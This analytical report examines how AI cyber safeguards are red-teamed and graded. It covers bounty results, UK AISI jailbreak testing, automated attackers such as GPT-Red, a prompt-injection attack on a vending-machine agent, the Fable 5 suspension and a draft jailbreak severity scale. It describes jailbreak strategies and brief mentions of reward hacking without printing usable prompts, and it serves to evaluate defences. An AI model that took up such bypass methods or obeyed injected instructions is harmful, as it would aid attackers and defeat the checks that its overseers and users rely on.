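| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards | Five days to adapt an existing attack, about five more on another technique | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | No task completed |
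| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

Based on the public contest's figures, participants spent an average of 36 seconds on each attempt. Most attempts were therefore probably quick variations on an idea, and the 1,000 hours are a better measure of the work involved than the 100,000 attempts. Both successes were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and each needed task-specific preparation.

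Participants worked in Claude Code on a platform run by Gray Swan. They could write the model's standing instructions, give it extra tools and send several prompts in one attempt. But they had no API access for automated attacks, and they couldn't go back after a block.

The rule against going back matters most for long tasks. In a hypothetical task of 20 steps, each with an independent 10% chance of triggering a block, an attacker who can return to the previous step needs about 22 tries at individual steps to finish, while one who must start again after every block needs about 72. If the chance of a block is 30%, the figures are about 29 and 4,200. With real safeguards, a blocked step may stay blocked however often the attacker repeats it, so going back would help less than in this example.

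The public attacked Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5, but the two models had different probes. The private bounty avoided this mismatch by using Fable 5. However, it drew only a fiftieth as many entries as the public contest, because Anthropic had to verify the participants and the programme was short.

Trajectory Labs had the most serious success, with one strategy that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox despite the Fable-style safeguards. The team had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards, then spent five days making it work on the launch version, using custom software and repeated attempts. Fable 5's underlying model is far better than Opus 4.8 at writing Firefox exploits, so the strategy would be more dangerous if it worked on Fable 5. The result contradicts Anthropic's claim about several days of expert attack only if one completed task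 counts as a failure.

Trajectory Labs found jailbreaks for simpler tasks, but they did not work on other tasks. In its second effort, it used an established technique for finding universal jailbreaks, got some answers to single questions, and made limited progress on agentic work.

The other contractors' results are weaker evidence. 10a Labs used established techniques for about 20 hours, which shows that a criminal who tries well-known tricks for a few days is likely to fail at this task. We can infer little from this about someone who invents a new one. ALICE noticed that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Its testers failed to complete a task, but we can't judge how strong that evidence is without knowing how long they worked.

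### What UK AISI found

UK AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Its red-teamers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive work, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They extended it to agentic work with about two more days of testing, and it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and were still modifying the attack to try to achieve this when Fable 5 launched on June 9.

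The institute had got further against GPT-5.5 in an evaluation published in the spring. According to The Decoder, the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates.

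UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the system before UK AISI attacked it again. In every round, the testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often in only hours. Some of these worked on long agentic tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI doesn't break the results down by round, so outsiders can't tell whether jailbreaks became harder to find as the fixes accumulated.

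Unlike some older jailbreaks, those for GPT-5.6 also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. If a new jailbreak appears after every round of repairs, the repairs are probably blocking individual jailbreaks without fixing the underlying weakness.

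Less has been published about later models. UK AISI's September work on GPT-6 Astra examined whether the model carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, not whether criminals could misuse it. As of late October, no post on the institute's blog had a title announcing a test of cyber safeguards on a model newer than GPT-5.5. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 appeared in the developers' system cards instead.

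OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra describes work by four private organisations, but none by UK AISI. The four found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack had to unlock behaviour that the company's policies prohibit, and OpenAI then used ExploitBench to check how much of its ability the model retained. For GPT-5.6, the initial test of a universal jailbreak had been whether it produced prohibited output on several examples. The absence of qualifying jailbreaks for Astra may therefore be partly due to a stricter standard, though Astra also resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's internal red-teaming, much of it done with privileged access to the safeguards, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then worked to block them.

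### What inside access adds

In the GPT-5.6 tests, UK AISI could see far more than a customer can. It had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that judges the model's responses. It also saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Testers call this grey-box access because it lies between an outsider's view and complete knowledge of the system.

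An ordinary attacker may learn only that a request failed, so an attempt that gets past three layers of protection and fails at the fourth looks the same as one that fails at the first. Live labels show the tester which layer blocked the request, and the monitor's reasoning may show why. Each failure then narrows the search, so a team can take hours to find a weakness that might otherwise take much longer.

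UK AISI and OpenAI worked together even more closely in 2025, when UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with some safeguards removed. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. Otherwise, a strong layer of protection can hide a weak one, which matters once someone defeats the strong layer.

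Testers who have access over several rounds can check the developer's repairs. A single test can show that a jailbreak worked on a certain day, but the developer will usually have changed the system by the time customers use it. Checking the repairs can easily go wrong, as the unfinished check of GPT-5.5 shows. Testers also learn more about the system over repeated rounds, so a quick success in a late round may be partly due to what they learned earlier.

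Because of this help, UK AISI's times probably overstate how fast a criminal could break GPT-5.6. But criminals have other advantages, such as unlimited time. They could also find the same weaknesses without inside information, through luck or persistence.

### Why the hours can't be compared

UK AISI warns against ranking the models by how long their safeguards lasted. GPT-5.5's lasted six hours, while after more than two days the institute had no reliable success on long tasks against Fable 5. Its time on Fable 5 was short, and it had to adapt its methods substantially to long agentic tasks. Some of the two days presumably went into tools that the institute can use again, so a later model might be broken sooner even if its safeguards were just as good.

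Differences in access also complicate the comparison. OpenAI says it gave UK AISI live labels and the monitor's reasoning for GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic mentions only open-ended testing of the launch version in its account of the Fable 5 test. If UK AISI saw less of Anthropic's system, it would have needed longer to break equally strong safeguards. For a fair comparison, equally skilled testers would have to attack both systems with the same access and tasks, and without a head start on either.

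UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares the time needed to jailbreak two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak. The later model took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The claim that safeguards became about 40 times harder to break comes from this comparison.

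Both tests used requests about biological misuse. Developers had defended this area especially heavily, with extra monitors designed to recognise such requests, and a strict filter there disrupts fewer harmless uses. A biology monitor does not protect against requests for malware. UK AISI found that jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse were often much easier to find, and that progress outside biology had been much more limited. The 40-fold figure is therefore not evidence of a similar improvement in cyber safeguards. The 7 hours for biology and the 6 hours for GPT-5.5 are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and kinds of request.

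The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. On the earlier model, the expert could use a published jailbreak, so the 10 minutes include no time for inventing one. Much of the 40-fold difference may come from having to create an attack instead of looking one up, so it doesn't mean that inventing one became 40 times harder. The change is still an improvement for the public, since most would-be attackers can look up a jailbreak but few can invent one.

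Being more capable does not necessarily make newer models harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect relationship). How much effort the company had put into its safeguards mattered most. By the end of 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

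### Why a contest and an institute can disagree

The verdicts on Fable 5 conflict less than they seem to because the contest and UK AISI counted different things. The contest required participants to complete a task. UK AISI also reported answers to single questions and runs of several malicious steps, most of which would presumably have earned nothing in the contest. The two largely agree on long criminal tasks, which nobody could finish reliably before launch.

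Partial success is more useful to some criminals than to others. A novice who wants the model to do the whole job gains little from an agent that stops after a few steps, but a skilled attacker may be stuck on a single problem, and one answer could be enough.

Hours also count for less when they are spread over many people. Suppose a jailbreak takes one skilled person 20 hours to find, with each step building on the last. If 500 people each try for two hours and don't share what they learn, they will spend 1,000 hours and never find it. A tester at an institute could find it in a working week. Contests sometimes attract someone that skilled and persistent, as the winners of Anthropic's earlier challenge show, but readers can't tell from the total hours whether such a person took part.

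Two results for the same launch safeguards also seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's unnamed partner got no answers to harmful single questions, even with 30 known jailbreaks, while UK AISI got answers to such questions with a jailbreak it had developed itself. Developers can train their classifiers to catch public jailbreaks, so testing with those alone sets only a minimum standard.

Contests are therefore better evidence about the many attackers who would give up after an evening, and institutes' tests are better evidence about the few who would keep going. A developer that wants to know about both groups needs both kinds of test. It could also reduce the disagreement between their results by having the contest record partial successes and the institute report how many contest tasks it completed.

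### What the public gets to read

The companies that make the models published most of these results. Anthropic named three of its outside testers besides UK AISI and left a fourth anonymous. OpenAI did not name the four private organisations that attacked GPT-5.6, and it published only a summary of an internal report, leaving out details that might help attackers. In these accounts, neither company says what the hired testers may publish themselves.

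A contract can require confidentiality, let the developer review a text before publication, or leave the tester free to publish after a delay. If the developer can decide what to release after seeing the findings, readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones are missing. For example, if it hires five teams, each with an independent 50% chance of finding a serious jailbreak, there is a 97% chance that at least one team finds none. The developer could then publish only that team's report. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish findings that reflect badly on their safeguards, including UK AISI's, but outsiders can't judge what they may have left out.

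The public tends to get more detail when the tester publishes its own results. The precise figure of six hours for GPT-5.5 comes from UK AISI's own evaluation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI summarised the institute's findings, and the public learned only that the jailbreaks often took "hours". Anthropic took a middle course for Fable 5 by quoting UK AISI's statement in its system card, including the warning about comparing hours.

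Outside researchers without access to a model's internals or the testers' records can examine only what companies write about their tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the document with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with system cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, but did not test the models.

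Keeping a working jailbreak secret makes sense, at least until the developer has fixed it. But a contract signed before testing begins can protect the method and still commit both sides to publishing how many hours the testers worked, what access they had, what counted as success and how many jailbreaks they found. These facts would help criminals very little. If they had been published for GPT-5.6, readers would know whether UK AISI needed longer in the last round than in the first.

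## Attacking the safeguards with automated systems

A developer may change its classifiers several times before a release, and it can't bring back four human red teams after every change. An AI model can repeat the same attacks each time and make far more attempts than people can. Its skill also stays the same from one target to the next, so its results are easier to compare than the hours UK AISI spent on different systems.

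OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes an AI model the company trained to attack other models, gives another reason to automate attacks. Human campaigns take a long time to design and run. The successful attacks they produce are useful examples, but they are too few and too similar to train a model to resist attacks.

Automated tests can still start from what human testers found. While preparing its o1 models, OpenAI turned the results of human campaigns into evaluations that it could repeat on later models. Re-running old attacks after a change, to check that they still fail, is called regression testing. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none of the cyber ones led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. Regression tests can't find new kinds of attack, so developers also run automated searches.

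### How an automated attack works

Most automated red-teaming runs in a loop. An attacker, which is an AI model, receives a goal that the safeguards should stop it from reaching and sends the target a request. The target answers, or its safeguards block the request. A grader, which may be another AI model or an ordinary program, scores the result. The attacker then changes its approach and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

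An ordinary model would refuse to attack the safeguards, so developers use one they have trained not to refuse. They can instruct it to behave like a human red-teamer, as Anthropic does, or train it to attack by rewarding its successes, as OpenAI does.

Developers can also save the prompts that the attacker writes and send them to every new model. A fixed test like this is easy to repeat, but the attacker can't respond to what the target does. In an adaptive test, the attacker writes new prompts for each model.

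### Anthropic's agent

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran its automated attacker, the version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse, against several Claude models. The agent had up to 400 turns and could rewind after a block, so it could split each short cyber task into smaller pieces, as a real attacker could.

The agent completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, so the older safeguards did little to stop a persistent automated attacker. It completed 5% on Fable 5. The attacker and the budget were the same and Fable 5 is the most capable of the three models, so the drop is good evidence that the new safeguards work.

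By September 2026, the test was called rewind-attacker and had a revised set of tasks, including ransomware, moving stolen data off a network, exploiting known flaws, controlling compromised machines remotely and self-replication. Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, upgraded one of its graders and ran the test eight times on each model. Because of these changes, the new scores cannot be compared with June's, so the company also retested Fable 5.

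Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, even though Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards to block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 did at launch. But the new model is better at writing exploits, so a criminal who got past the safeguards would gain more.

### What the remaining 5% means

Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a sign of significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and dual-use. According to the trade publication SC Media, the company said some were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. It also said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

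This has some merit. A criminal has little need for Fable 5 on a simple task, since the same agent got Opus 4.8 to complete more than half of the set. The two successes in the public bug bounty were also on simpler, more dual-use tasks. Longer tasks should be harder to finish because they give the classifier more time to detect a pattern.

But encrypting files on a remote server is also a central part of a ransomware attack, and an offender can build a crime from simple pieces. The outside tests also don't entirely fit Anthropic's reading. Trajectory Labs got a working Firefox exploit past very similar safeguards, though on Opus 4.8 rather than the production system. UK AISI sometimes got several malicious steps out of the launch version itself.

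Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing which tasks the agent completed. If those tasks are too harmless to matter, they don't belong in the test, and removing them would probably lower the 57% and the 73% as well.

A better attacker might also have achieved more than 5%. The agent used an older and weaker model than Fable 5 and, judging by the September description, worked from instructions alone. OpenAI found that its specially trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded more often and processed less text than a GPT-5.5 that had only been told to attack. The comparison used ten data-theft scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. Anthropic may well be right that the completed tasks would do little harm, but the 5% is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against the best available attacker.

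### OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This is equivalent to running 1,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, chips used to run AI models, for about a month.

OpenAI tested its best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software. To succeed with the safeguards on, the attacker had to get past every layer of them throughout hundreds of tool calls.

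| Condition | CyberGym success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, before repairs | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, after repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, so blocking caused almost all of the drop from 83.0% to 10.0%. An attack that works on a tenth of the tasks is also a weak universal jailbreak, well below the 75% that FAR.AI requires in its ranking. The final 0% applies only to this attack, which OpenAI already had when it made the repairs.

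UK AISI, meanwhile, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The comparison is rough because the institute used inside information and may have used automated methods too, and OpenAI doesn't give CyberGym scores for the institute's jailbreaks. Still, the institute's results are a strong reason not to treat GPU-hours as a measure of safety, because a program can spend a very long time varying an idea that doesn't work while a person thinks of a different one.

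OpenAI reports an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra. The figure counts only the computing that Astra itself used, not what the attacker or any helper models used. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing power, so the figure doesn't mean that it tested Astra less. OpenAI thinks that any model of this type probably has some universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

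### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a real failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and still complete their original task. A defender therefore can't earn the reward by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally because it would also be useful to criminals.

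The published results on GPT-Red mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. These attacks threaten the agent's user, so the results don't measure how well safeguards stop a criminal from getting help with malware. They do show that an automated attacker can outperform people. In scenarios that differed from its training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

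GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation before attacking the real system. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Someone attacking a hosted model would find it harder to practise this way, because they can't copy the developer's filters and have to test their attacks on the live service.

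### Why older models look worse than they are

GPT-Red and other attackers also wrote OpenAI's fixed jailbreak sets to beat earlier GPT models. The cyber refusal rates OpenAI published before the launch, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore probably exaggerate the improvement.

An older and a newer model that are equally robust might each comply with 1,000 out of 10,000 prompts, with 500 of those prompts working on both. If a tester keeps only the 1,000 prompts that work on the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse half. Keeping only the prompts that work on the newer model would reverse the result.

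The real effect must be smaller than in this example, since Sol refused more than half of the prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the older models to score lower and that those scores don't represent performance on real traffic. Astra's 91.5% may also overstate its performance, because nobody had chosen these prompts for their success against Astra.

OpenAI's adaptive test is fairer because the same attackers start afresh on each model. They converse with the model and change their strategy over several turns. The model passes at a given attacker budget only if it withstands every attempt. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, and Astra did better than its predecessors. Astra therefore seems more robust, but the jump from 59% to 91.5% is not a reliable measure of the improvement.

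### When the grader is wrong

A test that requires the model to withstand every attempt also requires the grader to be right every time. If a grader wrongly marks 1 in 200 harmless answers as harmful, a perfect model has about a 39% chance of failing a test of 100 attempts. OpenAI warned of this problem when it reported the results for GPT-5.6. It expected more variation at high attacker budgets and treated the scores as a rough indication.

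One remedy is to check the successes again. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in which fixed disguises almost never worked, used three AI models to judge every apparent success again and took the majority verdict. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, though, so the real improvement is likely smaller.

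Rechecking apparent successes also won't find successes that the first grader missed. This can be a serious gap, since FAR.AI's graders missed 11.4% of real successes in cybersecurity.

In agentic tasks, a program can confirm that the files on a test machine are encrypted, but not which model encrypted them. Anthropic's attacker can write code itself, so it could do the hard part and leave the target only a trivial part. It might also satisfy the check without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Anthropic uses a separate AI grader to look for that.

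Trajectory Labs' testers obtained exploits in four sessions when they attacked Fable 5.1, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps each time. A grader that looked only at the final result, and not at which model did the work, would have counted all four against Fable 5.1.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

An automated attacker rewarded only for success gains little by varying its methods. It may find one trick and use it a thousand times, in which case the thousand successes reveal only one weakness. Testers could make their totals more informative by grouping the attempts by technique and publishing the number of different techniques.

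Testers can also start an automated attacker with a wider range of strategies. The red-teaming company Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on many strategies, including attack techniques from its public contests. In September's tests of Fable 5.1, Shade worked on 24 code files, each with a known vulnerability. It got the model to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic allows, but it never got a working exploit.

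Shade also sent 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions in a chat. It got useful information from two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. With a sample of 100, the true success rate on similar harmful questions could be as high as about 3%. The result is still valuable because Gray Swan built both the attacker and the tasks independently of Anthropic.

### Training and testing with the same attacker

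The 5% may understate how often an unfamiliar attacker would succeed, because Fable 5's classifiers were trained partly on automated attacks. Anthropic developed the Opus 4.7 agent as part of its work to improve those classifiers, and it doesn't say whether it kept the agent's attacks out of the training data.

A near-perfect score against a familiar attacker doesn't show that a model's safeguards will withstand other attacks. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on prompt injections from GPT-Red, the model failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Yet UK AISI kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks for the same model. The two results don't contradict each other, because they involve different kinds of attack.

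OpenAI therefore also tested Astra with a held-out attacker, whose attacks it had not used in training. This attacker wrote half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak set. If half the prompts in the set behind the 91.5% were also its work, Astra refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar prompts, even if it refused every familiar one. Its training seems to have carried over fairly well to unfamiliar attacks.

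How strong this evidence is depends on how much the held-out attacker differs from the attackers used in training. Two attackers that the same company builds from similar models may produce similar attacks. OpenAI says the attackers in its adaptive test were also held out and were quite different from its training attackers, which makes Astra's improvement on that test more convincing.

A held-out attacker also stops being a held-out test once the developer uses its attacks to improve the safeguards. In its 2025 work with UK AISI, OpenAI tested its monitors against universal jailbreaks that the institute had found manually and automatically, and used those jailbreaks to improve the monitors. After that, the same jailbreaks could serve only as a regression test, and OpenAI needed new attacks to find out how the improved monitors would handle unfamiliar ones.

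### Attacks that need many attempts

AISI has reported that automated attacks succeeded against strong deployed classifiers. The usual response is to detect repeated probing and restrict the accounts responsible. If a service closed each account after ten blocked attempts, an automated search for a jailbreak that needed 10,000 blocked attempts would use up 1,000 accounts. That would deter many criminals, though not necessarily a group that can create or steal accounts cheaply. Restrictions would also be much less effective against someone who already has a working jailbreak, because that person may trigger hardly any blocks.

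## Grading a reported jailbreak and deciding how fast to act

People will keep finding jailbreaks, so a developer has to be able to tell an urgent report from a trivial one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. The proof does not address how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they do. That same month, Fable 5 was taken off the market for almost three weeks because of a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was.

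### The report that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on Thursday, according to officials cited in The Executive Brief's news digest *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*.

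On Friday, June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models, effective immediately. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's foreign-born employees needed the models for their work.

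Officials told The Executive Brief that they considered the model a security risk because people could bypass its safeguards, and that they had first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily. Anthropic, by contrast, told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could do the same things, and that the report did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In public, it called the controls "disproportionate".

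Amazon's view is harder to establish because most accounts of its role are secondhand. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), for instance, relies on the Wall Street Journal. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the evidence and joined the effort to write a common severity scale, so it presumably agrees that some jailbreaks matter more than others. That doesn't show how serious it thought this one was.

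Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she found the jailbreak easy to carry out but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

### What weaker models could do, and what the fix cost

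Anthropic checked whether less capable models could produce the same results. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the demonstration exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. A flaw is easier to find when the tester already knows which file it is in, and Anthropic doesn't say how much code each model had to search or how many attempts it got. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but doesn't say whether anyone tried it on harder code, where Fable 5 might have found flaws that the other models would miss.

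Anthropic called the finding a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin. That description fits the search for easy vulnerabilities better than it fits the exploit, because Anthropic classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use.

Anthropic fixed the weakness anyway, working with the government and training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, which goes further than Anthropic's own account.

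On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In Lutnick's account, Fable 5 had passed a government review, while Anthropic says it had fixed a borderline case.

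The fix caused more false positives for honest users. If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing, those users put up with extra interruptions for almost no gain in security. A developer can therefore do harm by grading a jailbreak too high as well as too low.

### Anthropic's draft scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level were three times as serious as the one below, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1, so a team with one critical report and ten low ones should spend most of its effort on the critical one.

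Graders score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already take the attacker just as far | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
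| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization depend on different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if only an expert hacker could pick out the few useful outputs from many bad ones. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with AI models an attacker needs to use the jailbreak, and graders assume the attacker already has the recipe. A jailbreak can therefore be very hard to operate and still yield expert-level exploits.

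"Do Anything Now", a jailbreak from ChatGPT's early days, is the classic example of one that scores high on breadth. Users could add it to almost any request on almost any forbidden subject, as the think tank CNAS (2026) explains.

Graders then add the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, however, they stop scoring and rate the finding CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that took no effort and produced nothing new would still get points on the other three axes. The risk score for the 832 banned accounts has no rule that a single zero settles the result.

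Graders may raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it: a single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the jailbreak will take a long time to fix; or the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's worked examples. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, as CJS-0 because the demonstration comes from ordinary tutorials.

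### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used Java logging component. In two hypothetical cases set in that month, a jailbroken model finds the flaw when no other tool can, so the capability gain is large. In another case, a present-day model does essentially the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is only informational.

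A CJS level therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools graders used for comparison. The rule against lowering a level presumably applies only within one assessment. If it applied forever, a grader today could not lower Log4Shell to zero.

### Applying the scale to Amazon's finding

In Anthropic's tests, the jailbreak added no capability, so it would be graded CJS-0 whatever its scores on the other axes. Those scores still help explain the alarm. The technique worked on more than one vulnerability, so its breadth was above zero, but its only publicly known successes were of one kind, finding flaws and, once, demonstrating how to exploit one. Moussouris found it easy to carry out, which suggests a high score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability would also be high, because the press had described the technique within days.

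The government and Anthropic may have been judging the jailbreak by different criteria. Anyone who cared mainly about how easy the safeguards were to bypass had reason to worry about a simple technique that was quickly becoming public. Anthropic focused more on what an attacker would gain, which Haiku 4.5 could already provide. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledges that Techzine knows few of the specifics.

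The verdict also depends heavily on the comparison with weaker models. If graders had found even a small capability gain, the scores for breadth, ease and discoverability would have counted too. Because this jailbreak is so easy and well known, the level would then presumably have been well above zero. How Anthropic carried out the comparison is therefore important.

### Problems with the scale

A developer that grades reports about its own model has an interest in low levels. The floor rule offers some protection, since nobody can lower a level after scoring. But a lenient grader can give low scores from the start, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. Resilient Cyber compares this to letting software vendors maintain the scoring system for their own vulnerabilities. Its author would prefer a body with wider membership to run the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation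 for software security that is developing a scoring system called AIVSS. The author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS.

Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. This lets outsiders disagree, but only about reports that Anthropic has already judged significant.

The moving baseline is sensible, but it ties the grade to other companies' decisions. In July, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro across weapons and cyber requests, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,200. Graders have to decide whether a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool for criminals.

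If a jailbreak's severity is graded against what other available models will do, the company with the weakest safeguards partly sets the baseline for everyone. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could then become more serious as soon as that company repairs its own model. Open-weight models are a more stable baseline because nobody can withdraw them, so Kimi K2.7 is perhaps the most informative model in Anthropic's comparison.

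0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier system used by a bug bounty programme for AI models, scores techniques from 0 to 10, with higher scores for those that work on more vendors' models. That is useful for deciding how many companies to warn. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that works everywhere may score lower, because attackers who can already use it on rival models gain less by using it on Fable 5.

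Adding the scores can also hide large differences. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. One jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other axes, and another scores 4 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. Both total 10, although the second gives attackers expert-level help and the first gives them very little. Graders can raise the second jailbreak's level but can't lower the first one's.

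Narrow jailbreaks are easy to underrate. A jailbreak that unblocks one task scores low for breadth, even if that task is the only step for which a skilled criminal needs the strongest model. Several narrow jailbreaks may also together cover a whole crime. The draft allows for this, but someone has to notice which findings combine. Twenty open findings already make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to check, and the list of findings won't include jailbreaks that only criminals know about.

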